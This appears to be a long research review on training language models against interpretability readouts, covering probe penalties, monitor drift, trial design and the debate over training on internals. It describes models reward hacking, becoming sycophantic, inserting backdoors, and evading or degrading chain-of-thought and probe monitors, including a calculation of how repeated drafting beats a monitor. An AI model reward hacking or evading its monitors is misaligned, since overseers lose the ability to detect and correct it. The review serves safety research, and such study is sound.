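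In a second task, the model answered medical questions and got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The original probe penalty did not reduce this sycophancy. A version that combined screening with easier questions and a lower threshold cut it by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. In a third task, writing short biographies, similar changes reduced invented facts by just 9 points. The probe for that task had caught 68 per cent of the bad examples in its own training data, but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared during reinforcement learning. A large language model that judged the text worked much better on this task.

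### Discounting the reward

A penalty can scale the reward down instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested both kinds of penalty on programming problems with a similar loophole. They built a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences about things other than programming, such as closing customer complaints without solving them. They scored each answer along this direction and rescaled the scores within each group of answers, so that z = 0 is the group average and z = 1 is one standard deviation above it.

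For answers with z above 0, the two versions are

additive: new reward = reward − αz

multiplicative: new reward = reward × (1 − α × logistic(z))

With α = 2 and z = 0.2, the additive version reduces a reward of 3.5 to 3.1, so hacking still gets a high reward. The multiplicative version makes the reward negative, because the logistic function is above one half for any positive z. With α = 1, the multiplicative version would leave the reward positive. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, one of the trained models, which hacked in 84.0 per cent of cases with α = 1 and in 24.9 per cent with α = 2.

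| Training with the loophole | Phi-4-mini, hacking | Phi-4-mini, problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacking | Llama-3.2-3B, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Additive, α = 2 | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |

The researchers measured the share of problems solved with the loophole closed. Models trained without any loophole solved 15.2 and 6.8 per cent, so the multiplicative version recovered most of the lost ability. When Wu and Tang used this version in training without a loophole, the models solved about as many problems as before. It could easily have done harm, because some answers in a group score above the group's average even when none is a hack.

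Wu and Tang write that they take the score from the last token of the prompt, but that token's activation would be the same for every answer to the prompt, so the score couldn't distinguish between them. They presumably mean the last token of the answer or of the whole text.

### Unsupported claims and unwanted influences

In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) used an internal signal to discourage claims that go beyond the evidence. In their system, one copy of a model plans the query, a second chooses documents and a third writes the answer. A small classifier, trained on pairs of true and false answers, estimates the risk of a false claim from the strength of certain attention outputs. All three copies receive the same reward, which is the answer's overlap with a correct answer minus a multiple of this risk.

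Answers with unsupported claims were 3.3 to 10.7 percentage points less common than with the strongest competing system, depending on the model. Jia and colleagues trained only small adapters and left the main weights and the classifier unchanged, to keep the signal stable. The comparison shows that a classifier trained on one set of questions can be useful in training on others, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty because it is between complete systems.

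Sometimes developers don't mind if a model represents a concept, as long as the concept doesn't affect a decision. For example, a model that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender but shouldn't use it. Fel and colleagues therefore penalise how much the output changes when the activation moves along the concept's direction. If the output is a simple weighted sum of the activations, this change is zero exactly when the weights are perpendicular to the direction. The penalty's gradient has to pass through the model's own computation, so a frozen copy can't be used instead.

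They tested this on an image model that had to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird by water, so the model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. The penalty raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 51.6 per cent to between 93 and 97.7 per cent. With some versions of the penalty, the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly. With the versions that gave the most accurate models, the probe's accuracy fell towards chance, so a penalty on influence can also leave developers without a working monitor. In language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method reduced sycophancy without changing the preference data, and refitted linear probes still worked afterwards.

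### Drift during training

Probes can become less accurate even if nobody trains against them, as Dingeto's experiment showed. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, the held-out probes did worst on the model trained with the text classifier, although its training used no probes. A drop in a probe's accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the penalty caused it.

Other probes have kept working after extensive training. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, the model became dishonest, but a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still read the true answer from its activations. Wu and Tang rebuilt their concept directions after training and found them almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). But they compared models trained without the shortcut penalty, so the result doesn't show whether a direction stays the same when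 training penalises it.

Wong and colleagues measured drift by running the same text through the original and the trained model and comparing the probe's scores. With the ordinary probe penalty, scores fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, although no gradient passed through the probe. So omitting E[grad R] doesn't guarantee a stable readout. The probe built from earlier hacking runs didn't drift in repeats of those runs, but its scores fell by 0.32 in the new runs, though it suppressed hacking in both.

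Developers can refit a probe during training to keep up with drift. Fel and colleagues re-estimated the background direction in their bird experiments every 100 steps, because the image model's representation of the background moved when they kept penalising the original direction. The right interval depends on how fast the representation changes, which depends on the learning rate and how much the penalty interferes with the task. Refitting also needs fresh labelled examples, which are easy to get for backgrounds in pictures but much harder for lies. A more current probe is not always a better training signal, since the frozen copy did better in the experiments on harmful answers.

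## How can one tell a better model from a better score?

To find out whether feedback has improved a model, researchers have to measure its behaviour separately from the readout. They also need a comparison in which the feedback contains no information, because a model can improve for reasons unrelated to the readout.

### Four possible results

With a falsehood probe, where a lower score is better, there are four possible results.

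| | Fewer false claims | As many false claims as before |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Possibly a real correction, though the feedback may not have caused it | A changed reading |
| Score stays the same | An improvement that the probe doesn't detect, or that drift has hidden | A model that can't use the feedback, or a test that is too small |

Even when a model and its score both improve, the feedback may deserve less credit than it gets. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in reinforcement learning, describes experiments that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. A probe that contributed nothing could look just as successful in a simple before-and-after comparison.

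The score can also fall without the model improving. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe separated right from wrong reasoning with an AUC of 0.787, against 0.590 for a classifier that saw only the text. The researchers then subtracted the probe's direction from the activations while the model was writing, which directly lowers the probe's score. Neither this nor three other ways of using the signal meaningfully improved accuracy. The researchers conclude that moving away from the "error" direction is not the same as moving towards correct reasoning.

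If false claims become rarer but the score doesn't change, the probe may be responding to something else, such as the topic, or the score may have drifted. The drift Baldelli and colleagues saw in their monitors could easily hide a real improvement of five points.

When neither improves, the problem may be the model's ability to act on feedback rather than the readout. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 19 models had to write text that met exact requirements, such as a word count. After each draft, a program correctly listed every remaining violation. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when told to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20. A trial of readouts should therefore include some plain, correct feedback to check that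 the model can act on feedback at all.

### A trial of feedback

A sound trial assigns tasks at random to four groups:

- **Real feedback.** The model answers, sees the readout for its answer, and may revise.
- **Sham feedback.** The model sees a readout in the same format that doesn't depend on its current answer.
- **Recheck.** The model gets a plain request to check its answer.
- **No feedback.** The first answer stands.

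In a hypothetical experiment, 30 per cent of a model's answers are faulty with no feedback, 24 per cent when it is asked to recheck them, 25 per cent with sham feedback and 20 per cent with real feedback. Real feedback lowers the fault rate by 10 points, but asking for a recheck lowers it by 6 without any readout. The information in the readout therefore accounts for 4 points if real feedback is compared with the recheck, or 5 if it is compared with the sham.

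The trial needs to compare real feedback with both sham feedback and a simple recheck, because sham warnings can do harm. If the fault rate were 30 per cent with sham feedback and 20 per cent with both real feedback and a recheck, real feedback would look 10 points better than the sham but be no better than asking the model to look again.

The sham should give warnings as often as the real feedback does, and its scores should be as high. Human trials often do this by replaying another participant's feedback, which also equalises how successful people feel, as *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy* explains. For models, researchers could use the scores from a different task. Baldelli and colleagues considered shuffling each session's own scores, which would keep the same range of values, but decided this would take too much computing.

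Whoever judges the answers shouldn't see the readout or know which group an answer came from. Removing the readout isn't enough, because a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" reveals the group. Judges could grade the final claims one at a time, without the surrounding text. They should also check that the model hasn't reduced its faults by saying less. Prasad and colleagues checked this for their trained Gemma without inserted revisions, and found 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. They also ran ten standard benchmarks, and most scores barely changed, though the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

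Finally, the model should do new tasks without feedback. For a model with fixed weights, these tasks must come later in the same conversation. For a trained model, the tasks show whether it has improved or only does better while a probe prompts it.

The tasks also have to be new to the model. One explanation for the success of random rewards is that Qwen had already seen the test. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculation problems and found that correct rewards improved performance steadily, while random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, because other researchers have reported gains from random rewards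 in models outside the Qwen family.

### How many tasks does a trial need?

Small trials often miss real improvements. A common standard is a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For two fault rates p and q, the number of tasks in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

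The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a fall from 30 to 20 per cent,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

so four groups need about 1,160 tasks. If the researchers compare real feedback with each of the other three groups, they should use a stricter level for each test. Dividing the 5 per cent by three raises the number to almost 390 per group.

Results with real and sham feedback usually differ by less. Detecting a difference between 25 and 20 per cent takes about 1,090 tasks per group, nearly four times as many as detecting one between 30 and 20 per cent.

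Researchers need fewer tasks if they give the same ones to both groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, which removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. This works well for language models because a model can start twice from the same draft, once with real feedback and once with sham feedback. If real feedback fixes a fault in 14 per cent of tasks and introduces one in 4 per cent, the fault rate falls by 10 percentage points, and the variance of the difference is 0.14 + 0.04 − 0.1² = 0.17. The trial then needs 7.84 × 0.17 / 0.1², or about 133 tasks, each run twice.

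Related questions make a score less precise. Ten questions about one document provide less evidence than ten questions about ten documents, because a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after allowing for this. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, offsetting that increase would take about nine times as many questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. As a check, it describes running the whole analysis on two samples from the same unchanged model. If the analysis often finds a difference between them, its error bars are too narrow.

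### Changed text or changed representation

After training, a probe's score can fall because the model writes different text or because it represents the same text differently. Researchers can separate the two by scoring the trained model's text twice, once on a frozen copy of the original model and once on the trained model.

Suppose the original model's text scores 60 on the original model, and the trained model's text scores 45 on the original model and 20 on the trained model. The score falls by 40 points in total. The new text accounts for 15 of them (60 − 45), since both of those scores come from the original model. The new representation accounts for the other 25 (45 − 20), since both of those scores are for the trained model's text.

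A fourth measurement, scoring the original text on the trained model, tests whether this split depends on the order of the changes. If that score is 35, changing the representation first lowers the score by 25 points, and changing the text then lowers it by another 15, so the split is the same in either order. If it is 30, changing the representation first attributes 30 points to the representation and 10 to the text. The effects of text and representation then depend on each other, and researchers should report both splits.

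Neither part is good or bad in itself. Even a lower score for the same text doesn't always indicate drift or evasion, because a deception probe should score a false sentence lower if the model has come to believe it.

So the researchers also have to count the faults. If the share of answers with faults fell only from 30 to 28 per cent while the score fell by 40 points, the score would be a poor measure of behaviour. But with 300 answers from each model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in faults runs from a 9-point fall to a 5-point rise. Reliably detecting a 2-point fall would take about 8,100 answers from each model. The researchers should decide before the trial how small a change would count as negligible. They should conclude that behaviour hasn't changed only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

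After training Gemma, Prasad and colleagues used their grading probes to pick the best of 32 revisions, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The shares of claims corrected and retracted were almost the same, so training seems to have left the probes' ranking of revisions intact. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, found that probe scores fell substantially for unchanged text.

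### New probes and held-out measures

A new probe fitted to the trained model's activations shows whether a simple classifier can still read the information. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the representation has changed. If both fail, the model may have stopped representing the concept, or it may represent it in a way that needs a more complex probe. There may also be too few faults left to train the new probe on.

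Success with a retrained probe doesn't mean the model behaves better. When Goel and colleagues let models reason step by step through arithmetic problems with an inserted error, their probe detected the error as well as before, but the models' accuracy on these problems fell to 1.2 per cent.

A held-out measure can reveal that a model has learned to satisfy one probe. It can reveal more when it differs more from the training signal. Wehner and Fritz kept two toxicity probes out of training and fitted them on separate responses. But the same text classifier labelled the examples for every probe and measured the toxicity of the final models. If the classifier misses a kind of veiled insult, the probes learn to treat such insults as harmless, and the final toxicity rate doesn't count them either. The shared classifier may also have biased the comparison between methods. The model trained directly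 on the classifier's preferences had the lowest toxicity rate, but it was the only one evaluated with the measure it had been trained on.

Human raters, who had no part in labelling the training data, would have been a stronger check. So would an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the text, such as whether a program passes hidden tests.

### Monitors that fail together

Two monitors that each miss 20 per cent of faults would together miss 4 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But if the second misses half of the faults the first misses, together they miss 10 per cent.

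Language models often serve as judges, and they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key may account for some of this agreement, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

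When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the grading model counted as correct. A developer who trains a model and then grades it with a larger one from the same family could overstate that model's accuracy for the same reason.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for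 human forecasters.

These results concern models answering questions, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors. They also don't show whether training against one monitor makes others worse. The blog post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, based on work at Aether Research, tested this with Qwen3-8B on programming tasks where the model could cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. The researchers penalised the model using one monitor at a time and kept the rest for evaluation. Some monitors were language models that read the output, with or without the model's reasoning, and two were probes, which always ran on a frozen copy of the model.

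The post distinguishes between evading a monitor and degrading it. If cheating used to score 0.9 and honest code 0.1, and cheating now scores 0.4, the model evades a monitor with a threshold of 0.5. But cheating still scores higher than honest code, so a lower threshold would catch it. A degraded monitor separates the two less well, so a new threshold can't fully restore its performance.

Most monitors degraded slightly even in runs with no penalty, so the researchers subtracted that amount from the other results. After this correction, training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against a weak language-model monitor degraded the probes, while training against a strong one made most of the other monitors better at spotting cheating. The size of each effect is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the experiments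 cover one model and one kind of task. Still, training against one type of monitor sometimes degraded the other, even though a probe and a language model that reads text seem like very different measures.

In one run, the model learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect, and the weak monitors stopped flagging its cheating. A strong monitor not used in the training still flagged the cheating, but it also gave honest code higher suspicion scores, probably because the model made the same claim about that code. The strong monitor's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.810.

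The damage usually built up gradually, so checking the held-out monitors several times during training gives a developer a better chance of noticing it than checking only at the end. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until those monitors look good, the monitors become part of the training signal and are no longer held out.

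## Should developers show models their readouts or train on them?

Training on a readout can improve a model, but developers can then no longer rely on that readout as a test they may need later. Most of the dispute is about how valuable that test is and whether developers can keep another one out of training. Showing a model its readouts without training on them is less risky because its weights don't change and developers can stop at any time. The risk grows if the model can look up its scores on demand or if the scores end up in later training data.

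### The case against training on readouts

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's output, not on what interpretability shows about how the model reached it. He argues that breaking this rule teaches the model to hide its method, so developers lose sight of it when they most need to see it.

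The experiments with frozen copies and accurate probes showed that models trained on readouts don't always learn to evade them. But part of the objection applies even when training goes well. A low score on a deception probe is reassuring if developers didn't train the model to produce it. After thousands of updates that rewarded low scores, developers should expect a low score both from an honest model and from a dishonest one whose deception the probe misses.

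*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises Matt MacDermott's numerical example of the difference between testing with a detector and training on it. Suppose that out of 100 ways to train a model, 10 produce an aligned model, which does what its developers intend, and 90 produce a misaligned one. A detector passes 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developers discard every model that fails, 18 remain and half of them are aligned. If the developers instead add the detector to the training loss, and models can easily learn to fool it, nearly every model passes but only about 10 per cent are aligned.

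Throwing models away is expensive because only 18 per cent pass in this example, so a developer would need five or six complete training runs, on average, to get one that does. The 10 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that the detector is easy to fool. Training on a more robust detector would be the better choice if more than half of the resulting models were aligned.

### The case for using internals

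Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on these methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All alignment training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and developers already accept this when they train on a model's answers. Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat activations differently. Internals might also make some goals easier to specify. A reward based on the answer alone is the same whether the model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it noticed it was being tested.

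Nanda argues that research is needed to find out whether developers should use these methods in frontier models, but he doesn't claim that they should. He expects training to take the easiest route to a high reward. The probe therefore has to be very robust if fooling it is the only way to do well on a task, but if an honest solution is also available, the probe only has to be harder to fool than the honest solution is to learn.

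*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), by the blogger williawa, makes a similar argument. Suppose a model gives 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 of them for reward hacking. Few of the other 16 will be reward hacks that the probe missed, so training mostly reinforces honest answers. More generally, williawa argues that every such method reduces both misbehaviour and interpretability, but at very different rates. The post ranks backpropagation through the probe as the worst option, a reward penalty as better, and a probe on a frozen copy of the model as better still.

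Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to control what a model learns from each training example. A model trained on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate learns both to do maths and to talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can break the gradient down into labelled features, which would let a developer keep the maths and discard the pirate style. Removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model still learns the style in another way, but Goodfire says that other algorithms do work. It also imagines a language model, guided by written principles, making such choices for every training example.

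This plan is easiest to accept for traits that anyone can check afterwards. For example, users will notice if a model still talks like a pirate. Nanda has few worries about using a model's internals to improve its coding style or help it adapt to a user's culture. But he thinks using them to train against reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect. Readouts of hidden motives could be the most useful in training, because a model's answers don't reveal those motives. But for the same reason, developers have few other ways to test whether the training worked.

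Critics doubt that the safeguards will keep working under stronger training. In *AI 177 Part 2* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that Goodfire's frozen copy is "definitely at least better" than probing the model during its own training, but he expects that with enough training pressure, the model will learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. A reply in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar objection to selecting features, arguing that nobody can label everything a model learns, so the pressure moves to the parts nobody understands.

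### Is interpretability a test worth saving?

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a reply to Nanda in which Bronson Schoen argues that training on activations leaves developers with fewer ways to test a model than training on answers does. If they train on answers, they can still check the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before answering, and if that becomes unreliable too, the activations that produced it. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may only have learned to hide it there, and developers have nothing further back to check.

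Nanda replies that interpretability includes many methods, which might not all fail at once. A linear probe might stop working while a more complex one still works, or a model that answers questions about activations might find what both probes miss. He also wrote in early 2026 that he didn't trust any existing lie detector and considered the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) to be experimental. On this view, critics of training on internals are protecting a test that might never be reliable enough to use.

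That reply has weakened over the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of their reasoning, developers depend more on activations to see it, and they lose more if training makes the activations misleading. Anthropic's investigations of model misconduct already often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

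Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. The training tools must take little compute, because they have to run on every example. For testing before release, developers can use slower tools, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire admits that this proposal is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a frontier model. The tools may also share weaknesses, because the most successful ones so far make the same assumption about how models represent concepts.

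Updating the probe during training makes it harder to have a working probe for testing the model afterwards. If developers train against a fixed probe, Nanda thinks they can probably fit a new one after training. If they refit the probe every 100 steps, each new probe finds the concept wherever it has moved, and training then penalises it there too. Nanda expects refitting to make the method more effective but eventually to leave a model that no probe can read. A commenter objects that if the model has moved its representation to another direction once, it will probably just do so again, so a further probe should still find it. Nobody has run such training for long enough to settle this.

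Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it hides misbehaviour. He thinks they should instead wait for evidence that it doesn't. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test whether a method hides misbehaviour, but says they would also have to show that any tool the method damaged had been useful. That could be difficult, since the companies know best what their internal monitors have caught.

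### Which parts must the signal leave untouched?

Steven Byrnes accepts that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's arguments apply to ordinary training of language models. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that the human brain already uses something like training on a readout. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is too far away to see. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to beliefs as well as to sensory input.

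If reward could change beliefs directly, people might learn to believe that their friends were always fine. Byrnes argues that this mostly doesn't happen because the brain updates beliefs when predictions turn out wrong and updates desires in response to reward. On this account, the reward system uses beliefs as input but adjusts only desires.

A small example shows why this protects the readout. Suppose a system represents a plan by two numbers, (1, 1), for how deceptive and how useful it is. Its desires give these numbers weights of 0 and 1, so the plan's value is

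0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1

A deception probe reads the number for deceptiveness and triggers a penalty, which changes the weights to −2 and 1. The plan's value falls to −1, and the system stops choosing it. The plan's representation is still (1, 1), so the probe would still detect it. In a language model, the same weights hold both knowledge and preferences, so an update could instead change the representation to (0, 1), which the probe would miss, and leave the model just as willing to deceive.

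Byrnes acknowledges that if the system already has two deceptive plans and only one sets off the probe, reward will still favour the other whenever the system happens to try it. The separation only prevents reward from directly creating such a plan by altering the beliefs. He doesn't think the separation is fully reliable in people either. In a comment, he suggests that some autistic adults learned in childhood to avoid eye contact and other triggers of overwhelming social reactions. In his account, they still understand perfectly well when someone is angry, but the understanding no longer sets off the reaction.

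It is unclear how to build this separation into a language model. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests gradient routing, which restricts each update to chosen weights, so that updates from the readout would reach only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter isn't sure that such weights exist, or that anyone could create them without making the model less capable. Williawa thinks Byrnes's arrangement is better than a frozen copy but expects it to be hard to achieve with current training methods.

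A frozen copy achieves part of what Byrnes wants, but it can't detect a motive that the trained model has since acquired and that doesn't show in the model's text.

### Conditions for training on a readout

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. Under his rule, developers may train on some measures of good behaviour as long as they keep others for testing and don't train on those or anything remotely similar. This would let a developer train on a probe, but not train on one deception probe and then test with another built from the same examples.

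Together with the results of the training experiments, this suggests four conditions for using a readout in training:

- No gradient passes through the readout.
- The probe is accurate, and the penalties for being flagged and for moving away from the original model are large enough.
- The model can find an honest answer that earns a good reward.
- At least one independent measure stays out of training.

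Developers can check the condition on gradients by reading their own code. Meeting that condition doesn't guarantee a stable readout, since Wong and colleagues found that scores drifted without any such gradient.

The condition on penalties is harder to check. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, from the research group FAR, found that models became honest in a programming task once both penalties were high enough, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. But the researchers knew which answers were hacks. A developer who didn't wouldn't be able to tell whether the penalties were high enough. A probe's accuracy before training isn't a reliable guide either, because it can fall sharply on the kinds of answer the model learns to give.

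A model may be able to complete some tasks honestly but not others. For a programming problem, developers can count how often the model solves it without cheating. In a long research project, they may not know whether any honest approach would succeed, and pressure to show results gives the model more incentive to fake them.

Independence is the hardest condition to establish, because two monitors may miss the same faults, or training against one may make the other worse. Developers can plant known faults in a model and count how many both monitors miss, but this gives weaker evidence about faults nobody has thought of. So developers can verify the first condition completely, but can only gather evidence for the rest.

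Research on written reasoning gives some support for using several different monitors. OpenAI found that a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought learned to cheat without mentioning it there. The monitor could see only the model's reasoning, not its actions, so hiding the intention was enough. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert subtle backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to design better backdoors when a monitor checked only its output, and to argue that the backdoors were harmless when a monitor checked only its reasoning. When monitors checked both, its reasoning no longer helped it insert backdoors undetected. But developers who train against every available monitor have none left for testing the model.

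Kokotajlo also warns against combining rewards for how a model reasons with rewards for what it achieves. A model that earns one reward for sounding honest and another for results it can only get by cheating will tend to cheat while sounding honest. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly found that rewards that conflicted in this way made written reasoning harder to monitor. They predicted no such harm from rewards that were unrelated or in agreement. Before training with a probe penalty, it is worth checking whether the penalty conflicts with the model's other rewards.

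### Using readouts without rewarding them

Developers can use a readout to improve training without including it in the reward. A commenter on williawa's post suggests watching a measure of reward hacking during training. When it rises, the developers would stop, find and fix the tasks that the model has learned to cheat on, and resume from a version saved before the cheating began. Since the model is never rewarded for a low score on the readout, any cheating that the readout misses arises by chance. The method only works if someone can find the loophole, and repeated restarts still favour models whose cheating the readout misses.

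Another proposal is to train on readouts only in the last stage of training. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares repeated training on readouts to natural selection. Training for greater ability creates new bad behaviour, training on the readout removes what the readout detects, and the next round starts from whatever survived. The post would therefore allow no capability training after the readout training. Developers would also evaluate the version from before the readout training and publish it alongside the new one. The earlier version is a sensible comparison, but evaluating it can't show what the last stage of training did. Publishing it would also release a model with any faults that stage was supposed to fix.

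### Showing a model its own readouts

A warning in a conversation can help with errors that the model represents but doesn't report, which is a good reason to use one for a shaky factual claim. The case for showing the model its score is weaker when a monitor is meant to catch deliberate misconduct, because a model trying to avoid detection could use the score to check whether it had succeeded.

Models have shown almost no ability to move a score while their text stays fixed, but they don't need that ability if they can write several drafts. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of a certain kind of harmful text. A model that submits one draft without seeing the score gets past the monitor 10 per cent of the time. If it can see the scores of ten drafts before submitting one, and the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

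1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Similar drafts tend to get similar scores, so the real figure would probably be lower. But a model that learned from each score could do better than random drafting.

Standing access would go further than occasional warnings by letting a model call tools at any time to inspect its activations, trace a mistake to the features or training examples behind it, and suggest a change to its own weights. This might produce much better explanations than models give now, and developers could use the same tools to check them. It would also show the model in detail where its monitors look. A model could run thousands of these analyses, and people can read only a small part of each one. If the model came to understand its own workings better than its developers did, they would have trouble judging whether a change it proposed would fix the problem. If they rewarded reassuring self-reports,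 they would again be training on a readout, this time one produced by the model itself.

Developers could show a model its factual errors while hiding its scores for deception and misuse, which applies Kokotajlo's rule to disclosure. The separation won't be perfect, because a falsehood probe and a deception probe may respond to some of the same features. Developers could also tell the model which claim is doubtful without giving the score, as Goodfire did with Gemma. Limiting how many drafts the model can score would reduce what it could learn, and logging every request would let developers see if it was looking for ways to get past the probes.

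### When readouts become training data

Showing a model its readouts can turn into training on them if the developer fine-tunes the next version on those conversations. If the developer keeps only the conversations that ended with a low score, it selects for low scores, as a reward would. If it keeps all of them, the next version learns to imitate whatever the earlier one did after seeing a high score, including any evasion that worked.

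Published readouts could have a weaker effect through pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of public text. A later model couldn't directly apply a released probe's weights, because the probe fits the activations of a different model. But published examples of text with their scores might teach the later model which kinds of wording trigger a probe. This matters most if developers build new probes from the same examples, since such probes often respond to wording. A paper that explains how a monitor works could also help a model plan how to evade it, although it also helps other researchers find the monitor's faults.

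Researchers don't yet know how large these effects are, but the precautions take little effort. Developers can remove conversations that contain readouts from their own training data. Researchers who publish scored examples can add a unique string of characters so that others can filter the examples out, as some benchmark authors already do. Developers can also build their final tests from examples they have never published or shown to a model.

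### What the large developers have said

The public statements closest to a policy concern the chain of thought. Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's method for training models to reason about safety rules. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that, according to OpenAI's paper on the method, the judge in reinforcement learning doesn't see the reasoning. Sam Bowman of Anthropic has described the same practice there. But Anthropic has repeatedly trained on the chain of thought by accident, and OpenAI's method includes an earlier stage that trains the model to imitate examples of reasoning. A rule against training on the chain of thought therefore needs checks on what the training system does.

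None of these statements covers activations. A company that keeps the chain of thought from a judge could still use probe scores in the reward. Google uses probes to monitor Gemini, but that doesn't show whether it would train on them. Lindsey's update makes monitoring activations a priority at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to protect those readouts but doesn't commit it to doing so.

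In early 2026, Nanda thought frontier companies were unlikely to adopt such training soon because it would complicate systems that are expensive to break. Another researcher replied under his post that the changes would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that adding a probe score to the reward would be much easier than adding a method that alters the gradient. He also pointed out that a standard reward model is already much like a probe on a network's last layer. The comparison fits best when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, since a reward model is usually a separate network that stays fixed while the main model trains.

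Nanda also doubted that Goodfire planned to sell these methods to frontier companies, which he thought could develop them themselves. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. According to the report, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Goodfire works on much more than training with probes, so the talks don't show that OpenAI intends to train its models on their readouts.
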